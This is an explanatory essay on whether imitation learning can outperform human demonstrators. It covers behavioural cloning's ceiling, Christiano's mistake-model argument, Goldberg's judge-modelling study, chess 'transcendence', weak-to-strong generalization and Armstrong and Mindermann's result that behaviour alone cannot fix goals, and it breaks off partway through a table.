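# Modelling human mistakes well enough to outperform human demonstrators in imitation learning

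## Why does a perfect imitator do no better than its teacher?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from records of someone else performing it. Engineers use it when a task is easier to demonstrate than to specify. For example, almost none of the many people who can drive across a town could write a formula that scores every possible way of doing it. The method has a long history in self-driving cars and robotics, and some researchers also describe training language models on human text as imitation learning.

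A system trained to imitate people usually ends up about as good as they are. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), a survey of the field, describes a common confusion about how a system that merely mimics an expert could beat that expert, and explains that such systems are generally not designed to. Imitation still has benefits, since a trained network may run faster than the expert and can make decisions without a person on hand. The limit applies to the quality of those decisions, and it can be proved from what the system optimises during training.

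### The terms

Demonstrations are records of the situations someone faced and the action they took in each. The demonstrator is the person or group who produced those records. Most papers use the term "expert", which assumes the demonstrator is skilled when that skill is in question.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A reward function is a numerical statement of what the demonstrator is trying to achieve, with higher numbers for better results. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write the expected reward of a policy π over a task of H steps as

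J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H],

which is the average total reward when π picks the actions. In imitation learning the system sees the actions and never the rewards. Foster and colleagues also stress that the demonstrator's policy can be any policy at all; nothing in their set-up requires it to be a good one.

Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. It trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation.

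The alternative is to ask what the demonstrator wanted. People get from goals to actions by some procedure, possibly a flawed one, called the planner. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats the planner as a function p that maps a reward function R to a policy. A person is then a pair (p, R) whose behaviour is p(R), and p contains all of the person's good sense and all of their biases. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, given an assumed planner. On the podcast AXRP (2020), the host, Daniel Filan, said to the alignment researcher Rohin Shah that to find out what people are trying to do, you have to find out how they are trying to do it, and Shah agreed.

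The planner that researchers most often assume is Boltzmann rationality, on which people choose better actions exponentially more often than worse ones. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the formula as

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)]),

where P(c) is the probability of choice c, E[U(c)] is its expected utility to the chooser, and β is a number that sets how reliably the better option wins. As *Human irrationality* (2021) explains, very large values of β give a person who always chooses best, and β = 0 gives one who chooses at random. The formula has a respectable derivation. Suppose all you know about a person is that their choices earn some satisfactory average reward. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) shows that the Boltzmann distribution is then the one with maximum entropy, meaning that it adds no further assumption about how the person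 chooses. It remains the default: *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes it as the standard model of human decision-making.

Here, a policy outperforms the demonstrator if its expected reward J is higher than the demonstrator's, with both measured by the demonstrator's own reward function.

### What cloning converges on

Write π_D for the demonstrator's policy. Cloning usually minimises the log loss, which penalises a policy π according to how little probability it gave to what the demonstrator actually did. With unlimited data, the loss in a situation s is

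L(π) = −Σ π_D(a|s) · log π(a|s),

summed over the possible actions a. A line of algebra splits this into two parts:

L(π) = H(π_D) + KL(π_D ‖ π).

The first part is the demonstrator's own unpredictability, which does not depend on π. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π's probabilities lie from the demonstrator's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. So the loss reaches its minimum only when π = π_D in every situation that the demonstrator visits. Statisticians call a loss with this property strictly proper, and *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) uses the same fact in its proofs. The result is easy to see for a task with few distinct situations. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) treats cloning as maximum-likelihood estimation, and there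 the best policy is a table of observed frequencies, which are the number of times the demonstrator took each action in a situation divided by the number of times that situation came up.

Two identical policies that start from the same point in the same world produce the same sequences of events with the same probabilities, so their expected rewards are equal. The argument doesn't depend on the reward function, so it holds whatever the demonstrator wanted.

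Real copies are only approximately right, and one might hope that the approximation leaves room for improvement. It leaves less and less. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, restate a theorem of Foster and colleagues that covers any two policies. Up to a constant factor, the gap between their expected rewards is at most

R · (√D + D),

where R is the range of the total reward and D is the squared Hellinger distance between the sequences of events that the two policies produce (another measure of difference, zero when they match). Since D is the same whichever policy comes first, the bound limits how far a copy can rise above its demonstrator just as it limits how far the copy can fall below. Every improvement in the fit narrows both.

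Foster and colleagues proved a companion result, and I think it carries more of the argument than the first.

For any two policies, there is some reward function under which one earns less reward than the other by about as much as the distance between them allows. So any policy that departs from the demonstrator's will do worse than the demonstrator under some possible goal. If a system has no information about the goal, only an exact copy is certain to do no worse.

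*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says the quality of the demonstrations sets a performance "ceiling", even when the imitation is perfect. Sriraman and colleagues demonstrated this with language models. Their teacher was a one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, and the task was GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At an ordinary sampling temperature (the setting for how randomly the model picks its words), the teacher solved 59.89% of the problems. At a temperature of four, it solved none. A smaller student model that cloned the high-temperature output also solved none throughout training, even though the teacher could solve most of the problems at the ordinary temperature. One method they tested did raise the student's score above zero, but it queried the teacher about the student's own attempts, which a fixed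 set of demonstrations does not allow. The teacher's errors came from artificial randomness, so the experiment illustrates the ceiling but is weak evidence about human mistakes.

### A commuter with two routes

Suppose a commuter can drive to work over a bridge in 20 minutes or round a ring road in 30. Over many months, the commuter takes the bridge on 7 days in 10 and the ring road on the other 3, and nothing in the record distinguishes one morning from another. The average journey is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 30 = 23 minutes.

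A self-driving car now learns the route by cloning. Let p be the probability that its policy gives to the bridge. The log loss is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p), and a few values show how it behaves:

| Probability of the bridge | Log loss | Average journey |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 25 minutes |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 23 minutes |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 21 minutes |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 20.1 minutes |
| 1 | infinite | 20 minutes |

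The loss is lowest at 0.7, so a perfect copy takes the ring road as often as the commuter did and also averages 23 minutes. The quickest policy in the table has the highest loss, because it gives zero probability to a choice the commuter made on 3 days in 10.

Suppose the commuter only wants to get to work, and takes the ring road on 3 days in 10 by mistake because the turning for the bridge is easy to miss. Then the car should always take the bridge. This would save 3 minutes a day on average, and the commuter would welcome the change.

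Now suppose that the ring road runs along the coast, that 3 mornings in 10 are clear, and that on a clear morning the commuter would gladly spend 15 minutes on the view. Count the view as 15 minutes saved, and a ring-road trip costs the commuter 15 minutes net, against 20 for the bridge. The commuter's average is now 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 15 = 18.5. A car that always takes the bridge averages 20, so the same "improvement" makes every day 1.5 minutes worse on average, by the commuter's own reckoning. (A copy matches the 18.5 only if it can see the weather too. A perfect fit means a fit to everything that the choice depended on.)

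Adding the weather to the record would not settle which explanation is true, because the commuter may daydream and miss the turning mainly on clear mornings.

### Christiano's argument

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano turned this observation into a general argument in a 2015 post titled *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He addressed a popular plan for making AI systems serve their users, which is to observe what the user says and does, infer the user's preferences, and then try to make the world better by those preferences. He said he liked the plan, but he thought it rested on the optimistic assumption that one can model a human as an imperfect rational agent and extract the real values that agent is imperfectly pursuing.

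To isolate this assumption, Christiano removed every other difficulty. In what he called the easy goal inference problem, the learner has unlimited computation and the complete human policy, a lookup table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations, so no situation is missing from its data. The learner only has to "find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano still considered the problem wide open and thought very little headway had been made on the general case.

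Inferring an expert's goals is clearly a powerful way to perform a task as well as the expert does. In the long run, though, many important uses of AI require better decisions than any available expert makes. Machine learning normally progresses by making models predict more accurately. When the models predict human behaviour, the limit of that progress is a perfect prediction of what the person would do, and a system that acts on this prediction only imitates the person. More data and larger models bring the system to that limit sooner but cannot take it further.

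Any improvement therefore has to come from something other than accuracy, and in IRL the only candidate is the mistake model, an explicit account of how the demonstrator's behaviour departs from what would best serve their goals. It determines which parts of the behaviour the system should discard and which it should keep. Christiano considered the mistake model "the main affair", though researchers had tended to treat it as a technical detail, a bit of noise added to make the equations fit.

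The commuter shows how much weight it bears. Sriraman and colleagues describe imperfect demonstrations as a mixture:

observed policy = (1 − η) × intended policy + η × slips,

where η is the share of choices that go wrong. Say that η is 0.3 and that every slip leads onto the ring road. Then the intended policy is to take the bridge every day. Or say that η is 0.7 and that every slip leads onto the bridge, because the commuter's old office was on that side and habit takes over. Then the intended policy is to take the ring road every day. Both versions give 7 days in 10 on the bridge, to the last decimal place, and they recommend opposite things. Sriraman and colleagues find the same in general: with the rate and pattern of the slips in hand a learner can recover the intended policy, and without them, or some assumption in their place, it may be impossible.

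Christiano thought a system could not learn the mistake model from data, at least with the usual techniques, because they need some way to tell a good model from a bad one. Accuracy works as a test for predicting behaviour, but not for separating the good part of a decision from the bad part, since two mistake models can disagree completely about that and still predict the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann later formalised this worry by proving that behaviour alone cannot determine which parts of it reflect goals and which reflect errors.

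He also didn't expect anyone to write the model down by hand. The mistake models of the time ranged from random noise in the observations to choices randomised with a bias towards better actions. Human decisions, as he put it, come out of a complicated mess of interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, and it isn't clear that there is a good answer to what a "perfect" human would do. He guessed that describing all the ways people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be no easier than describing human behaviour completely. Enough progress in cognitive science might establish what a "perfect" human would do, but he thought it more likely to show that the question was badly posed.

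The claim that accuracy ends in mimicry is close to a theorem, as the derivation above shows. But Christiano offers only a hunch that a mistake model is as hard to write as a full model of a person, and whether this is true depends heavily on the task. He grants that in narrow domains people behave roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right, so the approach can work for a task like driving from one place to another. For a commuter, it may be enough to model the driver as sometimes missing a turning. His doubts concern tasks like designing a city or running a company, where decisions have consequences that extend beyond any simple domain.

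### What the claim depends on

Shah brought Christiano's post to a wider audience in 2018, in a series on learning human values. One entry, *What is ambitious value learning?*, distinguishes two uses of IRL. Much work infers a reward function only to imitate people better, which at best matches human performance. The more ambitious work tries to capture what people care about well enough that a system optimising it does better than they could. A later entry, *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, describes the obvious approach, which is to infer the mistake model and the goals together, discard the mistake model, and optimise the goals. Shah adds that this cannot work without further assumptions.

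He stated the claim most compactly in *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, a January 2020 summary of the field's arguments. For an agent to outperform the process that generates its data, he wrote, "it must understand the ways in which that process makes mistakes". A system that has only human demonstrations of a task must therefore detect the mistakes in them to outperform humans. He called modelling people that accurately an unsolved problem on which there had been a little progress.

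The word "only" is very important there. The argument rests on three premises, which are easy to forget when one remembers the conclusion.

One assumption is that the demonstrations are the only evidence. If the car also had a clock and an instruction to prefer shorter journeys, it could try both routes and learn to take the bridge without modelling why the commuter took the other route. That is ordinary reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and error against a score. Asking the commuter would also provide further evidence. Systems that surpass people by these means don't contradict the claim, because they learned from more than demonstrations.

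The fit must also be perfect. An imperfect copy differs from its demonstrator, usually for the worse but occasionally for the better, and where people's errors vary at random, a copy can lose some of them without a mistake model. So Shah's "must understand" is a little too strong as a general statement about learning from data, though it is right about a system that has reproduced the demonstrator's policy exactly and has to decide what to change.

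Finally, the argument requires that nobody know anything about the goal beyond what the demonstrations show. In practice, engineers nearly always know something more and build it into the system without saying so. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) observes that much research on imitation learning assumes a single, near-optimal expert produced the data. This assumption is itself a model of mistakes, in which the expert makes hardly any. It may be fair for a skilled surgeon filmed at a routine operation, but it gives a system no reason to do anything the surgeon did not do.

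### Where inverse reinforcement learning leaves the demonstrator behind

Armstrong and Mindermann list outperforming humans among the reasons to learn a reward function rather than copy a policy, but inferring the reward function doesn't by itself produce the improvement. Suppose a system assumes the demonstrator uses planner p and finds a reward function R that accounts for the demonstrator exactly, so that p(R) = π_D. It then plans with the best planner available, p*, and follows the policy p*(R). Both policies use the same R, so any difference between them comes from the difference between p* and p, which is the mistake model.

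If we first assume that people choose perfectly, a commuter who takes both routes on mornings that are alike in every respect must find the two routes equally good. The inferred reward function therefore gives both routes the same reward, and no policy scores better by it than the commuter's own.

Boltzmann rationality changes the result. Let the reward be the number of minutes saved. The bridge is 10 minutes quicker, so the formula makes it exp(10β) times as likely as the ring road, and a ratio of 7 to 3 gives β ≈ 0.085 per minute. The model fits the record perfectly. Under it, every ring-road trip is an error, because the bridge has the higher reward and only the limited size of β explains the exceptions. A car that optimises the reward takes the bridge every day and saves the 3 minutes.

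Those 3 minutes came from the assumption. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to a rival family, random-utility models, in which people's valuations shift from one occasion to the next and they always choose what they value most at the time. If the random shifts follow a suitable distribution, such a model gives exactly the same probabilities as the Boltzmann formula. If the commuter took the ring road because their tastes had changed, those choices were not errors, and a car that always took the bridge would override the commuter's wishes on 3 days in 10.

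IRL can make one kind of gain, in new conditions, without any claim about mistakes. If the bridge closes for repairs and a ferry that takes 25 minutes opens, a cloned policy has no record of what the commuter does in that situation, but a system that has learned that the commuter values time can work out that the ferry beats the ring road. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis partly have such conditions in mind when they write that a policy built on an inferred reward function may equal or even surpass the expert's. On an ordinary morning, with the two familiar routes open, the system chooses differently from the commuter only on the trips that its planner counts as errors.

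## Which human mistakes can an imitator shed without modelling them?

Some imitators outperform the people they learned from without being given a model of those people's mistakes. Psychologists built the earliest ones in the 1960s, using simple formulas that were fitted to an expert's judgements and could be more accurate than the expert. Chess programs and language models have since done something similar. Each case is a possible counterexample to Christiano's claim that improving on a demonstrator requires a model of the demonstrator's mistakes.

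### A formula that beats the judge it copies

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic, based on the patients' scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear regression that predicted the ratings from the questionnaire's 11 scores. The fit used only these scores and the psychologist's ratings, not the patients' actual diagnoses (psychotic or neurotic).

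Goldberg then compared the psychologists' ratings and the formulas' predictions with the actual diagnoses. The correlation was 0.28 for the typical psychologist and 0.31 for the typical formula, and 86% of the formulas did better than the psychologist they were modelled on. When he fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% still did better.

The explanation is that people are inconsistent. A psychologist who sees the same profile on two different days may rate it differently because of boredom, tiredness or a distraction, whereas a formula always gives the same profile the same score. Goldberg put this into an equation for a judge's accuracy:

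accuracy = G · Rₑ · Rₛ + C · √(1 − Rₑ²) · √(1 − Rₛ²).

Here Rₑ is how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnoses, Rₛ is how well a linear formula predicts the judge's ratings, and G is how closely those two formulas agree. C captures any valid knowledge that the judge uses in a way no linear formula can express. Replacing the judge with the formula that predicts their ratings sets Rₛ to 1, so the second term disappears and the accuracy becomes G · Rₑ.

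For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. Perfect consistency therefore adds 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23 ≈ 0.072, and losing the non-linear knowledge subtracts about 0.046, which leaves the gain of roughly 0.03 that Goldberg observed. A linear formula can outperform the person it models even when the correct rule is non-linear. Goldberg cites an earlier experiment in which a person learned to rate figures by a deliberately non-linear rule and reached a correlation of 0.84, while a linear model of that person's answers reached 0.89.

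The gain does not change G. If a psychologist puts too much weight on one score for every patient, the regression copies the excess weight. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, Dawes calls such formulas "improper" because their weights come from a judge and are not the ones that best predict the outcome. A formula fitted to the actual diagnoses reached 0.46 from the same scores, so copying the typical psychologist without the inconsistency closed only about a sixth of the gap between 0.28 and 0.46.

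*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) reviewed 78 papers with 259 judgement tasks and almost 320,000 individual judgements. (The version published in 2008 gives 249 tasks.) People's judgements had an average correlation of 0.55 with the truth, while formulas fitted to those judgements averaged 0.64. The formulas' advantage was larger when the judges were less experienced or less consistent, and when the outcome was easier to predict.

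The exact size of that advantage is uncertain. Karelaia and Hogarth point out that only new cases can properly test such formulas, and their 0.64 is an estimate from existing data. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* adds that earlier meta-analyses failed to correct for problems such as measurement error. But Goldberg tested his formulas on new patients, and they usually kept their advantage.

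### Lowering the temperature

A regression predicts an average rating, so it doesn't reproduce the variation between a judge's good and bad days. A cloned policy does, because it learns the probability of every action, including the bad ones. Engineers can remove much of this variation after training by lowering the sampling temperature, T, which means raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. As T approaches zero, the probability of choosing the most likely action approaches 1.

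Suppose there are two possible answers and the right one has a probability of 0.6. A temperature of T = 0.25 raises each probability to the fourth power before rescaling, so the right answer's probability becomes 0.6⁴ / (0.6⁴ + 0.4⁴) ≈ 0.84. But if the right answer starts at 0.4, its probability falls to about 0.16.

| Temperature | Right answer, starting at 0.6 | Right answer, starting at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
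| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Sampling at a low temperature makes common choices more common whether or not they are right, so it helps only if the most common choice was the good one. The commuter took the bridge on 7 days in 10, so a car trained to imitate the commuter takes it on about 97% of days at T = 0.25. If the ring-road trips were slips, the car saves nearly all of the 3 minutes a day that the commuter was losing. If the commuter meant to take the ring road but drove to the bridge out of habit, the car makes that mistake almost every day.

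### Chess models that outplay their sources

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave the first formal definition of an imitator that beats everyone it learned from. Let f₁, …, f_k be the policies of k experts, let f̂ be the learned policy, and let R be the average reward of a policy on the test. Transcendence occurs when

R(f̂) > maxᵢ R(fᵢ),

which means that the learned policy earns more than the best single expert.

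Zhang and colleagues first show that the ceiling on exact copying also applies to a group of experts. They assume that each expert is equally likely to supply the answer in any situation, so a perfect copy of the data is the average of the experts' policies. Its reward is the average of their rewards, which can't be higher than the best expert's. The copy has to change to do better. They prove that a sufficiently low temperature produces transcendence exactly when the group's most popular choice earns more than the best expert does.

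The simplest case has only one expert, who knows the right answer but is careless. The expert picks an option at random with probability ρ and otherwise picks the best one. Zhang and colleagues prove that a copy sampled at a low enough temperature beats such an expert for any ρ below 1. Suppose there are ten options and ρ is 0.8. The expert picks the best option 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 28% of the time and each of the other nine 8% of the time. The right answer is still the most common one, so a copy that always takes the most common option is never wrong. A copy sampled at temperature T = 0.25 is still right about 94% of the time.

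For a test on real people's play, Zhang and colleagues trained neural networks of 50 million parameters on human games from Lichess, a free chess site. The networks learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given the board or the rules. Each network was trained only on games by players rated below a set cap, which was 1000, 1300 or 1500. Zhang and colleagues then rated each network by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess engine, set to three different levels.

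At a temperature of 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their data. The network capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. By Stockfish's estimates, the low temperature raised the 1000-capped network's chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits how weak players lose. They play reasonably for a while and then blunder at a critical moment. If different players blunder in different ways, no single blunder is very common, so the low temperature removes them all.

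Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500-capped network failed because its data were less diverse. They think a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. They found that players' moves in common positions became less varied as the cap rose. This is only modest support, because there were three networks and the measure leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat. Still, it is consistent with players up to 1500 largely sharing the same gaps in understanding. Lowering the temperature can't find a good move that hardly anyone in the data plays, and Zhang and colleagues say they have no evidence that it produces solutions a human expert couldn't devise.

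### What a group of specialists adds

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, describes three ways an imitator can beat its sources, and credits Tom Cunningham with a similar account in 2023. To test these, the team took the structure of a real database of facts and replaced the names with fictional ones, so that no language model could already know the answers. The new database had about 25,000 people, places and other entities and 54,500 facts connecting them. Simulated experts, each with their own true and false beliefs, wrote short paragraphs about these entities, and the team trained a language model on the paragraphs.

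**Denoising** works as it did in chess. The experts all write about the same things but make different errors, and a low temperature picks out the most common answer. In one test, each expert knew only 20% of the facts and held a randomly chosen false belief about each of the rest. At a low temperature, a model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly, while at a temperature of 1 its accuracy stayed close to the experts'. On a typical question, about 20 experts have the right answer and the other 80 are spread over many wrong ones, so the right answer is usually the most common.

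**Selection** doesn't need a low temperature. It requires that experts write more about the subjects they know. Say that a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time on their own subject and 30% of the time on the other's. On a test divided equally between the two subjects, each scores 60%. If each of them wrote 80% of the text on their own subject, an exact copy of that text is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time. If they had written equally about both subjects, the copy would score 60%. Abreu and colleagues state the general condition for two experts, a and b, as

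E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g_a(x) − g_b(x))] > 0,

where r is an expert's expected reward on question x and g is the probability that the text on that question came from that expert. In words, the better expert on a question must tend to be the one who wrote about it.

This avoids Zhang and colleagues' negative result by dropping their assumption that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. An exact copy still can't outperform its demonstrator. If the demonstrator is the group, the copy does exactly as well as the group, which had divided its work well enough to outperform any one member.

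To test selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert knowledge of either 1% or 10% of the whole. The model's accuracy was nearly perfect when there were enough experts and they kept mostly to their own areas. They propose selection as the remedy for misconceptions that non-experts share. But they seem to have generated the false beliefs by the same kind of random substitution as before, so denoising may account for part of the result.

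**Generalisation** covers questions that no single expert can answer. One expert might know where a person died, and another might know who governs that place. A model that learned both facts could combine them to say who governs the place where the person died. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model will learn to combine facts when doing so is simpler than memorising every combination. This requires the number of worked combinations in the training data to exceed the number of individual facts plus a constant for the complexity of combining them.

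A model trained on 80,000 combinations that each lay within one expert's knowledge got 34% right on combinations that crossed between experts, against 20% for a baseline that guessed from simple word associations. Rephrasing the individual facts in more varied ways raised the model's accuracy to 37%. Letting the model write down the intermediate step raised accuracy to more than 60%, because the model then only had to recall two facts that some expert had stated. The experts stated no false facts, so the test shows how an imitator can fill gaps in people's knowledge but not how it would handle their mistakes.

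### When everyone makes the same mistake

Denoising depends more on how errors are spread across the group than on how many there are. Each row of the table below describes a large hypothetical group of people answering 100 questions, each with two possible answers. In all three rows, the average person gets 60 right. The last column shows the score of an imitator that always gives the most common answer.

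| How the errors are spread | Average person | Imitator |
|---|---|---|
| On every question, 60% of people are right | 60 | 100 |
| Everyone is right on the same 60 questions and wrong on the same 40 | 60 | 60 |
| On 50 questions, 90% are right; on the other 50, only 30% are right | 60 | 50 |

The imitator sheds all the errors in the first row, where they are unrelated, and none in the second, where they are identical. In the third row, half the questions contain a trap that catches most people. The imitator gets all of those questions wrong, so it scores worse than the people it copied. Nothing in the record distinguishes the trap questions, because 70% of people agreeing on a wrong answer looks the same as 70% agreeing on the right one.

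The same limit applies to averages. If each judge's errors have variance σ² and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, the average of n judges has an error variance of

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

When ρ is zero, the error variance of the average approaches zero as the group grows. When ρ is 0.3, averaging 29 judges leaves about 32% of a single judge's error variance, and averaging a million would still leave 30%. Any bias that all the judges share adds further error, which averaging doesn't reduce.

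In Goldberg's study, the average of all 29 psychologists' ratings had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for the typical psychologist. A formula fitted to that average did no better (0.33), since averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. But a simple rule that adds three of the questionnaire's scores and subtracts two others reached 0.44, so the psychologists' pooled judgement missed much of the information they all had. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges have "common misconceptions" about the evidence, a simulation of them will weigh it wrongly too.

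The commuter's missed turning could also be a mistake that many drivers share. If a tree hides the sign for the bridge, 6 in 10 drivers in town may end up on the ring road when they meant to take the bridge. A car trained on all of them would take the bridge 40% of the time, and lowering its sampling temperature to 0.25 would cut that to 16%. Training on more drivers would only make the car more certain of the wrong route.

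### Students that know more than their teachers

Language models can also lose a teacher's mistakes without having many teachers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues tested at OpenAI whether a weak model could supervise a much stronger one. They used a small model at the level of GPT-2 to label examples of a task, mistakes included, and then trained GPT-4 on those labels. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. If the small model scored 60% and GPT-4 would have scored 90% with correct labels, for example, recovering half the gap would mean a score of 75%. GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap when they added a term to the training objective that rewarded it for confident predictions. OpenAI's public summary, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), adds that GPT-4 got hard problems right even where the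 small model had failed.

The usual explanation is that GPT-4 had already learned most of what the task required in its earlier training, and the labels mainly served to specify the task. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) describes this as complementary knowledge, in which a student that starts at 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a teacher with 70% accuracy, because each has learned things the other hasn't. To copy the teacher's errors, the student would have to learn an irregular set of exceptions to a rule it can easily follow.

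An imitator can learn its teacher's mistakes if training continues long enough. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a small network learning from a weaker one and finds that, with plenty of data, the student corrects the teacher's labels early in training but may get worse if training continues. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves that the expected difference in error between student and teacher depends on how far the student's predictions depart from the teacher's. A student that reproduces its teacher exactly therefore gains nothing, consistent with the theorem on exact copies.

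*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists earlier explanations of what keeps a student from fitting its teacher too closely: the student has more capacity than the teacher, it has stronger regularisation (a penalty on complicated solutions), or its training stops before it absorbs the teacher's errors. The paper also studies a student with the same capacity as its teacher, which cannot reproduce the teacher because it sees too few labelled examples. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) derives conditions, in a simplified type of network, under which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so a tenfold drop in the teacher's error goes with a hundredfold drop in the student's. It also identifies conditions under which the student does not improve on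 its teacher at all.

These analyses also distinguish errors that vary from errors built into the teacher. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), a study of linear regression, finds that a student can filter out the part of the teacher's error that varies most. But if the teacher is structurally unable to represent part of the truth, this limits how well the student can do, because matching the teacher means discarding information the student could have learned.

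Systematic errors that the student doesn't share are an exception. For example, a model will repeatedly make the same kind of mistake if it relies on a spurious correlation, a pattern that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) shows in a theoretical model that, under some conditions, a student relies on such patterns less than its teacher does, and that the gain increases as the two become less alike.

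It is less clear how much of this carries over to human teachers. A language model gets much of its prior knowledge from human writing, so it has probably learned many widespread human misconceptions too, and could lack the knowledge to correct them. Burns and colleagues also got particularly poor results for reward modelling, where a model learns to score a chatbot's replies by how good people would find them. That is the task in their study most like inferring what people want. None of their methods worked consistently in every setting, and they presented the methods as proofs of concept.

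### The mistake model inside these methods

These results are consistent with the proof that an exact copy does only as well as its demonstrator. Selection compares the copy with one member of a group instead of the whole group, and the other methods don't produce exact copies. The results do refute the stronger claim that a system must contain an explicit model of people's mistakes before it can correct any of them. The chess networks trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 had no such model, and both played better than anyone they learned from.

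But lowering the temperature is equivalent to using a particular mistake model. Under Boltzmann rationality, a choice with value U has a probability proportional to exp(βU). Raising this to the power 1/T gives

exp(βU)^(1/T) = exp((β/T) · U).

This is the behaviour of a person with the same goals and a larger β, which means fewer mistakes. At T = 0.25, the imitator acts like someone who wants exactly what the demonstrator wants and chooses four times as reliably, in the sense that β is four times as large. An engineer could have reached the same policy by inferring the commuter's reward function under Boltzmann rationality and then planning with 4β. (The equivalence holds for single choices. In a game or a long journey, lowering the temperature at each step doesn't make the system look any further ahead.)

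An engineer who turns down the temperature is assuming that people choose the best option more often than any other. Researchers usually state this as a requirement that errors be uncorrelated, which is slightly too weak, because the right answer also has to be more common than any single wrong one. If each of a thousand people independently chooses the wrong one of two answers 60% of the time, their errors are uncorrelated but the majority is still wrong.

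The other methods also make assumptions. A formula fitted to a judge's decisions treats every departure from the judge's average weighting as an error, so it discards even the exceptions the judge made for good reasons. Selection assumes that people say more about the subjects they understand. Weak-to-strong training assumes that when a label conflicts with the student's prior knowledge, the label is usually wrong. If the label records an unusual preference, the student may wrongly override it.

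In each of these experiments, the researchers could check the assumption. Goldberg had the patients' diagnoses, Zhang and colleagues had an opponent that could beat their networks, and Abreu and colleagues had written the facts themselves. From the demonstrations alone, they could not have told whether a group's most common choice was right or a shared mistake.

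## Can behaviour alone show which choices were mistakes?

In Christiano's easy goal inference problem, a learner knows what a person would do in every situation and has to work out what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann presented a proof at NeurIPS in 2018 that this isn't enough information, because every possible goal is consistent with the person's behaviour, including the exact opposite of their real one. They also argued that preferring the simplest theory, the usual way to choose between theories that fit equally well, doesn't solve the problem, though part of that argument is still a conjecture.

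### Any goal can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann work in a deliberately easy setting. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the person's policy π assigns one action to each situation. The learner knows the policy and the workings of the world perfectly, so observing more behaviour would not help it. It looks for a planner p and a reward function R compatible with the policy, meaning that p(R) = π.

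They prove that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π, so p(R) = π for every R.

So the behaviour doesn't restrict the goal. It hardly restricts the planner either, since any planner that could produce π from some reward function fits the behaviour when paired with that reward function. The record doesn't rule out a planner that ignores goals, though using one may seem like cheating, and planners that do respond to goals create the same ambiguity.

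### One fork in the road

Take a driver who comes to the same fork every morning and always takes the bridge, never the ring road. There is one situation and there are two actions. The constructions that Armstrong and Mindermann use for a whole human life shrink to three explanations of this driver:

| Explanation | Reward for the bridge | Reward for the ring road | How the driver chooses | What a system pursuing that reward does |
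|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher reward | Takes the bridge |
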